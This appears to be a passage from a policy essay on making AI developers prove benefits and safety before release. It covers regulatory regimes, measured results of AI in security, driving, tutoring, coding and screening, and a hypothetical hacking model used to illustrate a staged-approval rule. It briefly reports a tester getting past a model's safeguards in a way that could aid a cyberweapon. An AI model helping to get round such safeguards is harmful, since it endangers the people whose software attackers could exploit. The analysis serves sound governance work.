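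Meta's 2025 framework is more open about benefits. It commits the company to consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to release a model, and it emphasizes the advantages of publishing weights. But it doesn't set a standard of proof for those advantages or require that the people at risk get a fair share of them, so a small gain with weak evidence could still count in favor of release.

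Anthropic relies on a different kind of benefit. When it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That could be true, but every developer can claim to be the careful one, and they can't all be right. Under a company policy, each developer judges its own claim, while an outside regulator could at least compare them.

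The table compares the main regimes as of early December 2026. The bills and drafts are not law.

| Regime | Who must act | What they must show, and to what standard | Does benefit count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Developers, voluntarily | Hacking ability on classified tests; the framework is unpublished | Not as a condition of release |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Commerce Department | Standard undisclosed | Unknown |
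| MONITOR Act | Developer, before release | Enough to win approval | No benefit test reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer, before internal use or release | That the model meets government safety standards | No benefit test reported |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer, with licensed auditors; government in an emergency | Acceptable mitigation; the government must justify an emergency order | Yes, the total anticipated benefit |
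| Anthropic's draft | Government, in court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not as a condition of release |
| State laws | Developer publishes and reports; the state proves violations | A safety framework and truthful reports | No |
| EU general-purpose models | Developer | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks; under the Code, that they are acceptable with a safety margin | Not formally |
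| EU live face recognition | Police, before a judge or independent authority | Strict necessity and proportionality, from objective evidence or clear indications | Yes, for three listed purposes |
| EU early use of high-risk AI | Applicant, before a national authority | Exceptional reasons, and that the system meets the safety requirements | Yes, but only to excuse a late assessment |
| US vehicle exemptions | Manufacturer | Public interest, plus equivalent safety or another listed ground | Yes |
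| US agency waivers | The agency's own AI officer | A written finding that compliance would raise overall risk or impede critical work | Yes, as harm avoided |
| Company frameworks | Developer's own staff | That risks are acceptable, to the company's satisfaction | Sometimes, with no set standard of proof |

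## Claimed and measured benefits of deployed AI

Researchers have measured the benefits of AI in software security, driverless cars, tutoring, programming and breast screening, although in most cases no rule required proof of benefit. The benefits often look much larger when measured at an early step than at a later one. For example, AI has found thousands of software flaws, but maintainers have repaired only a small share of them. Driverless cars are the main exception, because researchers counted injuries directly.

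### Software flaws found and fixed

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected defenders to give them a head start on attackers. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Outsiders can't tell what happened to most of these, because the partners repair their own products privately. They can follow only the part in which Anthropic scans open-source software and reports flaws to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. The table gives the totals Anthropic (2026) published for November 2.

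| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Maintainers have fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of the unfixed ones are probably false alarms.

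Critics use a lower figure. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. The larger total of 629 is the better measure of benefit because, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report.

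The trend looks worse than the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the ledger, while the number marked "fixed" rose by 15. Garrity calls the results "a staggering failure".

That is too harsh, because nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries are newer than September 8 and many maintainers have had little time to respond. A fairer test would count how many of the flaws Anthropic reported in one month had been fixed six months later. Garrity also treats the ledger's 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second entry for a flaw the company had already listed itself. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it is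 not a neutral judge either.

In May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and the company gave three reasons for the gap. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was missing some repairs. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the flaws reported that spring, so the first reason no longer applies to them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described another bottleneck, in the human review that takes place before maintainers see a flaw. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

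Sending unreviewed reports avoids that bottleneck by leaving the review to maintainers. The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 of the reports it received from Anthropic. Its maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck. By contrast, Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2 percent of the findings reviewed by outside firms as real flaws, including any that the maintainer sees no reason to fix. Anthropic has also put $35 million in Claude credits toward organizations that help maintainers, SecurityWeek reports, but maintainers mostly lack time, and the credits pay for the use of an AI model.

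Companies that scan their own code do better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Business customers of a separate Anthropic tool, which ran on a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The open-source figures therefore understate the total gains for all defenders by an unknown amount.

None of these numbers measures whether the people at risk are safer. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the company exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time, and nobody can tell which without a comparison group. If attackers would never have used most of these flaws, fixing them brought little benefit.

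### Driverless cars and human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which amounts to 841 fewer crashes in total. For crashes that caused a serious injury or death, it calculates a 95 percent reduction.

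To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts with the crash reports that it must file with federal regulators. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities. It then adjusts the human crash rate for the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous. It also raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

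That last adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer.

Waymo chose the outcomes and the method, and it has an interest in the answer, but it publishes a list of the reports it used so others can repeat the calculation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the reduction for injury crashes was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

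The institute's study is a useful check on Waymo's analysis but a weaker one on its data, since both rely on what the company reports. The institute wants the federal reporting system improved. The study's results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures may be right, because the institute's includes minor collisions and Waymo's doesn't, but a company that could pick its outcome after seeing the data would prefer the one with the larger reduction.

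People outside the cars have benefited too. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with about 65. These people bought nothing from Waymo and bear much of the risk, so this is good evidence of the kind a fair-share test would require. But a rate per mile doesn't account for any extra driving. If robotaxis attract passengers who would otherwise take a train, pedestrians will encounter more cars, even though each car is safer.

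The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo's record is worse. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, shortly after three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another seemed to try to get around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the state had already imposed restrictions and corrections after similar incidents in May. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, its second freeway halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) notes that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

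Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, Fortune reported that month. The incidents would therefore not appear in a count of injury crashes, although construction workers had been in danger several times. The state banned the cars from freeways without waiting for an injury, but left them on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so the company now has the burden of proof for freeways.

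### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026 found a large gain, a small gain and a loss. Google DeepMind reported the large gain in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Students used a tutor based on Google's Gemini in teacher-led sessions for eight weeks, and their math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google describes the gain as more than a year of typical progress, which is true, but students there typically learn little in a year.

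*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low) tested the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The gains were small and resembled those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering one than about the effect of learning from one. A regulator would care about the effect of offering it, because releasing a tutor makes it available to students.

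In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues studied courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. They compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

An earlier experiment suggests one way this can happen. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave Turkish high school students a chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practiced math. Their practice scores rose by 48 percent, but they did 17 percent worse than other students on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm, but it didn't improve exam results. Nobody has shown that this happened at the American university.

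The three trials of 2026 differ in age group, country, product and the teacher's role, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. Google tested its own product in the Sierra Leone trial, which is a reason for someone else to repeat it. The students who bear the risk of a bad tutor also stand to gain from a good one, but not equally. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students improved most.

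### More code, but not as much more software

Companies that buy AI coding tools expect their programmers to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not fall.

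A developer told to double their number of pull requests can do so by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Even when more pull requests reflect more work, customers gain nothing until the company releases a better program and they use it.

According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

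A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and reviewing, testing and planning take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, the total work falls to 77 percent of what it was, and the same team can produce 30 percent more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could produce only 56 percent more unless the other tasks also got faster.

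Releases may also have become better or larger, which a count of releases would not show. Neither finding measures the effects on people who depend on the software and would suffer from its mistakes. To prove that faster coding benefits the public, a developer would need to measure something these people experience, such as how often a hospital's records system fails.

### Breast screening

The best trial of the five concerned mammograms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial, led by Lund University, tested whether AI could save much of their time without missing more cancers. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI. The software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and the software marked suspicious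 areas for them.

In early results published in 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported that the AI group needed 44 percent fewer readings. Screening in that group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29 percent more than the 5.0 found in the other group, with almost no increase in false alarms.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because some would never have caused harm. Detection is only an early sign of benefit, like the tumor shrinkage that the FDA accepts in accelerated approval. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. These cancers are often more dangerous, and a better screening program should leave fewer of them.

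Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12 percent fewer than the 1.76 in the other group. The margin of error runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the drop could be due to chance. The result still met the trial's target of showing that AI screening was not appreciably worse.

Screening with AI therefore saved labor, and women were probably no worse off. A larger benefit to them is plausible but unproven. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers it found might have become dangerous later, but the trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

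Few medical AI products have evidence this good. The FDA clears most of them because they are similar enough to a device already on the market, and this route usually doesn't require a trial of patient benefit. Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared through 2023. Six reported data from randomized trials, and three reported patient outcomes. Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices and found randomized studies for 12. Some companies run trials after clearance, which these counts would miss. But hospitals could buy nearly all of these products before anyone had published proof that patients benefited.

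### Evidence a benefit test could use

| Deployment | Earlier or broader measure | Measure closer to the final benefit | Who supplied the data | Gain to people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos for defenders | 5,087 open-source flaws reported | 629 fixed | Anthropic, with outside review of some flaws | Unknown |
| Waymo | 68% fewer reportable crashes | 81% fewer injury crashes | Waymo's required reports, which the insurers' institute analyzed | Large on city streets, unproven on freeways |
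| AI tutors | Access to a tutor | From 0.26 standard deviations better to 0.37 worse | Google in one trial, other researchers in two | Depends on the setting |
| AI coding tools | Up to 180% more coding activity | 30% more releases | Researchers | Not measured |
| AI breast screening | 29% more cancers found | 12% fewer interval cancers, possibly by chance | University researchers | Probably no worse off |

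Intermediate measures overstated the final benefit in security, programming and screening, but not for Waymo, whose cars avoided injuries even more reliably than minor collisions. A regulator therefore can't discount every early result by the same amount. It could instead ask the developer to measure results as close as possible to the final benefit for the people the product is supposed to help.

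A result also supports permitting only deployments similar to what the researchers tested. An eight-week test with a teacher in Sierra Leone is weak evidence for an AI tutor that American students use alone, and millions of safe miles on city streets did not prepare Waymo's cars for a closed freeway lane.

Good evidence can arrive quickly if the outcome is common. The Sierra Leone trial needed only eight weeks of tutoring. At the rates Waymo reports, 5 million miles of driving would bring about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and 3 with Waymo's cars, a clear difference. Over the same distance, human drivers would have only about one crash with a serious injury, too few for a comparison. In the MASAI trial, researchers could count readings almost at once, but the final results came out three years after the last woman joined. The 400-hospital trial suggested earlier could compare repairs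 within months, but comparing major break-ins might take years because few hospitals suffer one in a given month.

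## A benefit test for risky AI capabilities, and the objections to it

Some people would require AI developers to prove a model's benefits before releasing it, and others would require only proof of safety. Critics of both requirements would let developers release a model unless someone shows that it does harm. A regulator could combine these ideas by setting a limit on the risk of catastrophe and requiring proof of benefit for risks below that limit.

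### The proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has made one of the most demanding proposals. Developers of systems above a set level of capability would need approval before deployment, as drug companies do for new drugs. They would have to show that the system poses no undue risk and that its expected benefits outweigh its risks and harmful side effects. The word "expected" sets a stricter standard than "potential", the word used in the open letter from Encode Justice and the institute, because a developer must discount an expected benefit by the chance that it never arrives.

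The institute's president, Max Tegmark, later described a narrower rule. He told Fortune (2025) that he would like "an FDA for AI" that would require companies to convince experts that their models are safe before selling them. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has also called for approval modeled on the FDA's.

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would make high-risk AI unlawful until its provider justifies it. In the extract published in barnoldlaw's *Regulating AI* (2023), they would require the provider to demonstrate security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They don't list a comparison of total benefits and risks. They would begin with the largest companies, and suggest applying the requirement once one million people use or are affected by a system.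 They argue partly from users' dependence on AI. When Italian regulators blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, many users were distressed, so by then both banning the systems and leaving them running would have hurt people.

Other researchers would require proof of safety alone. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster and that developers show they stay below it. For example, the limit might be 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled hacking that creates a major national security risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could argue this in a safety case. The developer states what counts as safe enough, argues that the system meets that standard, supplies the evidence, and says under what conditions the argument holds. The reviewer assumes that the system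 is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners in other industries mostly consider them effective.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) would require proof throughout a model's development, as American aviation regulators do for new aircraft. A developer would need permission before a very large training run. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and on experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer may deploy it.

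Critics want to keep the opposite default. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, in Reason magazine, criticizes a Hawaii bill that would require innovators to show that their products do no harm, and would allow regulation even on speculative evidence. It cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who called this approach "trial without error." He argued that if people must know how an action will turn out before they take it, they can't do anything, and existing dangers persist because nobody may try a remedy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, would treat algorithms as innocent until proven guilty and rely mostly on existing law, such as product liability.

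In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. He would regulate harmful uses instead of the models.

Wildavsky's argument is very strong against a rule that demands certainty but much weaker against one that tolerates a small risk. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, for example, a developer has to show only that the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million.

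### A rule in six steps

Under a combined rule, the regulator would first have to show that a model is dangerous enough to need justification. The developer would then have to prove everything else.

| Step | Who has the burden | What they must prove | Individual proof or block exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Regulator | The model has a dangerous capability well beyond existing tools | Individual proof; models below the line need no permission |
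| Safety floor | Developer | The chance of catastrophe is below a fixed limit | Individual proof |
| Benefits | Developer | Each affected group gains more than it loses | Individual proof, except for a small first stage |
| Alternative | Developer | No less risky release would do nearly as well | Individual proof, except for a small first stage |
| Staged access | Developer | Measured results meet a threshold set in advance | Block exemption for a first stage with vetted users; individual proof for each expansion |
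| Expiry | Developer | The benefits have continued | Individual proof for renewal; block exemption for minor updates |

Ferret is a hypothetical AI model that finds and exploits software flaws. Its developer already sells a version that refuses most hacking requests and now wants to sell one that doesn't. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

### The trigger

The regulator tests Ferret on 50 simulated company networks. Ferret breaks into 30 of them without human help, while the best publicly available tool breaks into five. The regulator announced in advance that breaking into at least ten more networks than that tool would count as a substantial increase, so Ferret needs permission. The law has to give the regulator access to the model for this test. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the burden of proof by testing as little as possible.

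In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues also recommend judging an increase in risk against an appropriate base case. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues show why in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Researchers had reported that chatbots gave students useful pointers for starting a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, so restricting the chatbots would have done little about that danger.

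A comparison like this could have narrowed the dispute over the export controls of June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a trusted company had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Running the same test on Fable and its rivals would have shown whose account was more accurate.

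Howard's preference for regulating use works well for a hospital or an employer, which the authorities can find and fine, but poorly for anonymous attackers in other countries, who are already breaking the law. The trigger partly fits his preference because it applies only to release, so the developer can train and study Ferret without proving any benefit. But the rule doesn't cover the developer's internal use of Ferret, and Salvador considers unsanctioned internal use one of the main ways a company could evade approval.

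Foreign rivals and downloadable models are the hardest problem at this step. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that American limits on releases could hand Chinese developers a victory. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that competitors were already closing the gap with Mythos. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, Ferret no longer meets the trigger, so a refusal only delays attackers' access to such a tool. If a rival needs eight months to catch up and software makers repair 100 flaws a month, they can repair 800 before attackers get a comparable tool. If the rival needs three weeks, they can repair about 70, and the refusal mainly causes the developer to lose customers.

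No national rule can solve that second case, which would take an agreement among the countries whose companies can build such models. The comparison also makes each reckless release easier to justify than the last. The regulator could freeze the list of existing tools for a year at a time, but it would then sometimes restrict models that add very little danger.

### A floor that benefits can't buy off

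Before the regulator considers any benefits, the developer has to prove that the chance of a catastrophe is below a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, a chance too small for anyone to measure directly. If a safeguard never fails in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent sure only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

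The developer therefore has to break the risk into parts. It might estimate a 1-in-10 chance each year that a hostile group gets an account, a 1-in-100 chance that monitoring misses the group, and a 1-in-200 chance that the resulting attack is catastrophic. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200,000, which meets the limit. But a group clever enough to pass the identity check may also be good at avoiding detection. If monitoring would miss such a group one time in 10, the overall chance is 1 in 20,000, and Ferret fails. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for this kind of uncertainty. If the developer published Ferret's weights, neither the identity check nor the monitoring would apply, and Ferret would almost certainly fail.

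The floor is the best answer to the opposite worry, that a benefit test could permit dangerous systems because their promised benefits are so large. Suppose a developer claims a 10 percent chance that its model will produce medical advances worth $10 trillion. The expected benefit is $1 trillion, which outweighs the $500 billion expected cost of a 1 percent chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe. A simple comparison of benefits and risks, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would favor release. With the floor, the developer fails because a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is a thousand times the limit.

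A floor expressed as a probability also avoids the opposite mistake of requiring the regulator to refuse everything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety engineers combine an event's probability with its severity, so even a negligible chance of human extinction can appear to be an infinite risk, which no benefit could outweigh.

Meta's published policy has a similar structure. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it commits the company to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the policy's catastrophic scenarios if the company can't reduce the risk, and to weigh benefits only for models below that level of risk. But each company sets its own limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists making those limits consistent across companies as an unsolved problem.

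A floor doesn't completely remove the danger, because someone still has to decide whether the evidence supports a risk of 1 in 200,000 or 1 in 20,000. An official who has just heard about a cure for cancer may find the lower risk more believable. The regulator can reduce this temptation by having one team rule on safety before another team receives the benefit claim, but it can't prevent politicians from raising the limit when a popular product exceeds it.

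### Benefits for each affected group

Ferret's developer next has to show that each affected group gains more than it loses. Because the restricted version is already on sale, the developer can count only the benefits that removing the blocks would add.

The developer needs to prove only enough benefit to outweigh the added danger. This answers the most common objection at this step, which is that nobody can list all the benefits of a general-purpose model in advance. If customers later discover that Ferret is also good at finding faults in medical devices, the developer can add that benefit when it applies for renewal.

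This reply is incomplete, because people discover some uses only when millions experiment with a product. A small first stage will miss those uses, and a developer can't prove a benefit that nobody has imagined. The test is therefore biased toward refusing capabilities with such benefits, which is a reason to keep the list of dangerous capabilities short.

Measuring even the expected benefits takes care, because early customers are seldom typical. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares firms in Project Glasswing with 27 others. Before the project began, the Glasswing firms disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month each, while the comparison firms averaged five. The comparison firms also had other AI tools, so they help show what a stronger model adds. Ferret's developer would need a similar comparison group, and the regulator would have to approve it before the results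 came in.

### Staged access and slow repairs

Developers can give defenders better access than attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three ways to do this: promoting a tool to defenders, managing who gets it, and denying it by default. The paper distinguishes "keystone defenders" from critical organizations with weak security. Giving Ferret first to teams that maintain widely used software would protect many people who never use the model. The American government also used a limited release in June 2026, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to vetted users two weeks after imposing export controls, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

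A block exemption lets Ferret's developer begin with 200 vetted security teams, on its own servers, once it has met the safety floor. The developer doesn't yet have to prove a benefit, because it will use this first stage to collect the evidence. Over six months, the teams report 480 serious flaws in software used by small clinics, which aren't Ferret's customers. The software makers can repair 100 flaws a month, so they keep up. Clinics install half of the repairs before attackers would have used the flaws, and each of those repairs prevents half a break-in on average, for a total of 120. Over the same period, criminals using stolen accounts cause 40 break-ins at clinics with Ferret's help.

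The regulator has announced that it will allow wider access only if Ferret prevents at least two break-ins at clinics for every one it enables. This threshold leaves some room for measurement error. The developer then applies to expand access to 5,000 teams, which it expects to report 300 flaws a month.

| Over six months | 200 teams | 5,000 teams, repairs keep up | 5,000 teams, repairs lag |
|---|---|---|---|
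| Flaws reported | 480 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Flaws repaired | 480 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Repairs that clinics install in time | 240 | 900 | 300 |
| Break-ins prevented at clinics | 120 | 450 | 150 |
| Break-ins enabled at clinics | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Prevented for each one enabled | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If the software makers can still repair only 100 flaws a month, 25 times as many teams would increase repairs by 25 percent. Another 1,200 known flaws would remain unrepaired, and attackers could learn about them. To meet the threshold, the makers would have to repair about 267 flaws a month. The developer could pay for the extra staff, or it could ask for a smaller expansion that enables no more than 75 break-ins.

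The separate test for clinics matters because Ferret can pass a total-welfare test while leaving clinics worse off. Suppose large hospitals install 90 percent of the 600 repairs in time, avoiding 270 break-ins and suffering 100 that Ferret enables. Across hospitals and clinics together, Ferret then prevents 420 break-ins and enables 300.

We can use the same figures to answer the question about alternatives. The less risky option, leaving Ferret with the first 200 teams, prevents a net 80 break-ins at clinics every six months. Expanding prevents 250 if repairs keep up, but adds 50 if repairs lag.

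Slow repairs are a realistic assumption. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find software flaws, reports that the time from report to repair has not changed noticeably. Outside maintainers have fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws reported to them in bulk, and the problem is older than language models. Well-staffed teams do much better. In 2026, Chrome's developers took 36 to 45 days to fix a flaw from a typical outside report, but 16 to 26 days when the report credited an AI system.

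*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue, which keeps growing if flaws arrive faster than an organization can fix them. In the mathematical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the slower of discovery and repair determines how secure a system is, so speeding up the faster one may achieve little. In its numerical example, AI speeds up repairs so much that discovery becomes the slower step. A regulator therefore has to measure both speeds, and might reasonably approve an expansion in one industry and refuse it in another.

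### The cost of delay

If repairs would have kept up, a regulator that takes six months to approve the expansion causes a net increase of 170 break-ins at the clinics. With a medical product, such a delay could lead to deaths. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts complained that the June export controls kept defenders from using the best models.

The best reply is to let the first stage begin quickly and to choose users who can deliver much of the benefit by themselves. The regulator also needs a deadline for deciding on each expansion and a faster route for emergencies. If the regulator misses a deadline, the current stage should continue, so that the developer keeps the permission it already has but can't win an expansion by overwhelming officials with paperwork.

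That isn't enough when a benefit requires wide access from the start. A model that helps people recognize a fast-moving fraud does little good if only 200 teams can use it. Wildavsky was right that caution harms people too. Some will suffer from a delay that protects others, and the regulator can only try to keep the delay short.

### Expiry and updates

Ferret's permission for each stage lasts a year. To renew it, the developer must meet the same threshold with new results. If the developer doesn't apply in time, it goes back to selling only the restricted version. The first permission includes a notice of this rule to customers, so that they keep another way to check their software.

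Developers update their models too often to apply for permission each time. The FDA faced the same problem with AI medical devices. Its solution, described in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), is to let manufacturers submit a plan that specifies which later changes are acceptable and which require a new review. This works like a block exemption for updates. Under such a plan, Ferret's developer could improve the model without a new review as long as it broke into no more than 33 of the 50 test networks and its safeguards still passed their tests.

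The same paper finds that the FDA reviews devices more strictly before sale than it monitors them afterward. A regulator that pre-approves updates therefore has to spot-check them, because many small changes can add up to a different product.

### Large firms and small ones

If the required proof costs $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 percent of that revenue on it, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 percent. Howard warns that licensing would entrench the largest companies and make the licensing board one of the most powerful bodies in the world. Guha and colleagues share the concern about competition, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that compliance costs can increase market concentration.

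Most small firms would never face this cost, because their models wouldn't meet the trigger. For firms whose models did meet it, the regulator could pay for the capability test and finance outcome studies from a levy based on revenue. A small company with a dangerous model would still have to meet the same safety floor, because its lack of money doesn't reduce the risk to the clinics' patients.

Developers that publish their weights can't comply with staged access or expiry, so these measures don't help them. The rule therefore favors companies that run models on their own servers, and many of those companies are large. Howard considers this a grave mistake, because he expects a world with many well-equipped defenders to be safer than one in which a few companies control the best tools. The Ferret example suggests that which world is safer depends on whether defenders can repair flaws as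 fast as attackers can use them. Where they can't, restricting the weights is probably worth the real loss of competition.

### Capture and political favor

Regulated companies often shape the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this risk is especially high in AI because the technology moves fast and a few firms hold most of the resources and know much more than the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises similar worries about a central regulator and proposes private governance as an alternative. But private reviewers may not be more independent, since companies can capture auditors too.

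Politicians can also misuse the power to refuse. giga.law's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* reports that a federal judge mostly sided with Anthropic in its lawsuit over the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Shortly before the export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

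A benefit test gives officials more room for favoritism than a safety test does, because they also decide whose benefits matter. An administration could value a friendly company's promises highly and dismiss a critic's. The best protection is to limit officials' discretion with a narrow, published measure, such as break-ins prevented at clinics, and to require written reasons and allow appeals. However, the regulator will then ignore some real benefits that the measure doesn't cover.

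Even with these protections, a court could take a year to overturn an unfair refusal, and by then a competitor may already have the customers. A country whose government routinely ignores its own rules would do better with automatic thresholds and very little discretion, or with no benefit test.

### Free speech and due process

An American regulator would need a new law. The Commerce Department relied on export rules in June, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to explicitly authorize an approval system.

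Such a law could still conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. EFF helped establish in the 1990s that computer code can be speech, but the U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects software or the text a model produces. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms people write to train models, and probably the text people produce with models, but not the models' weights.

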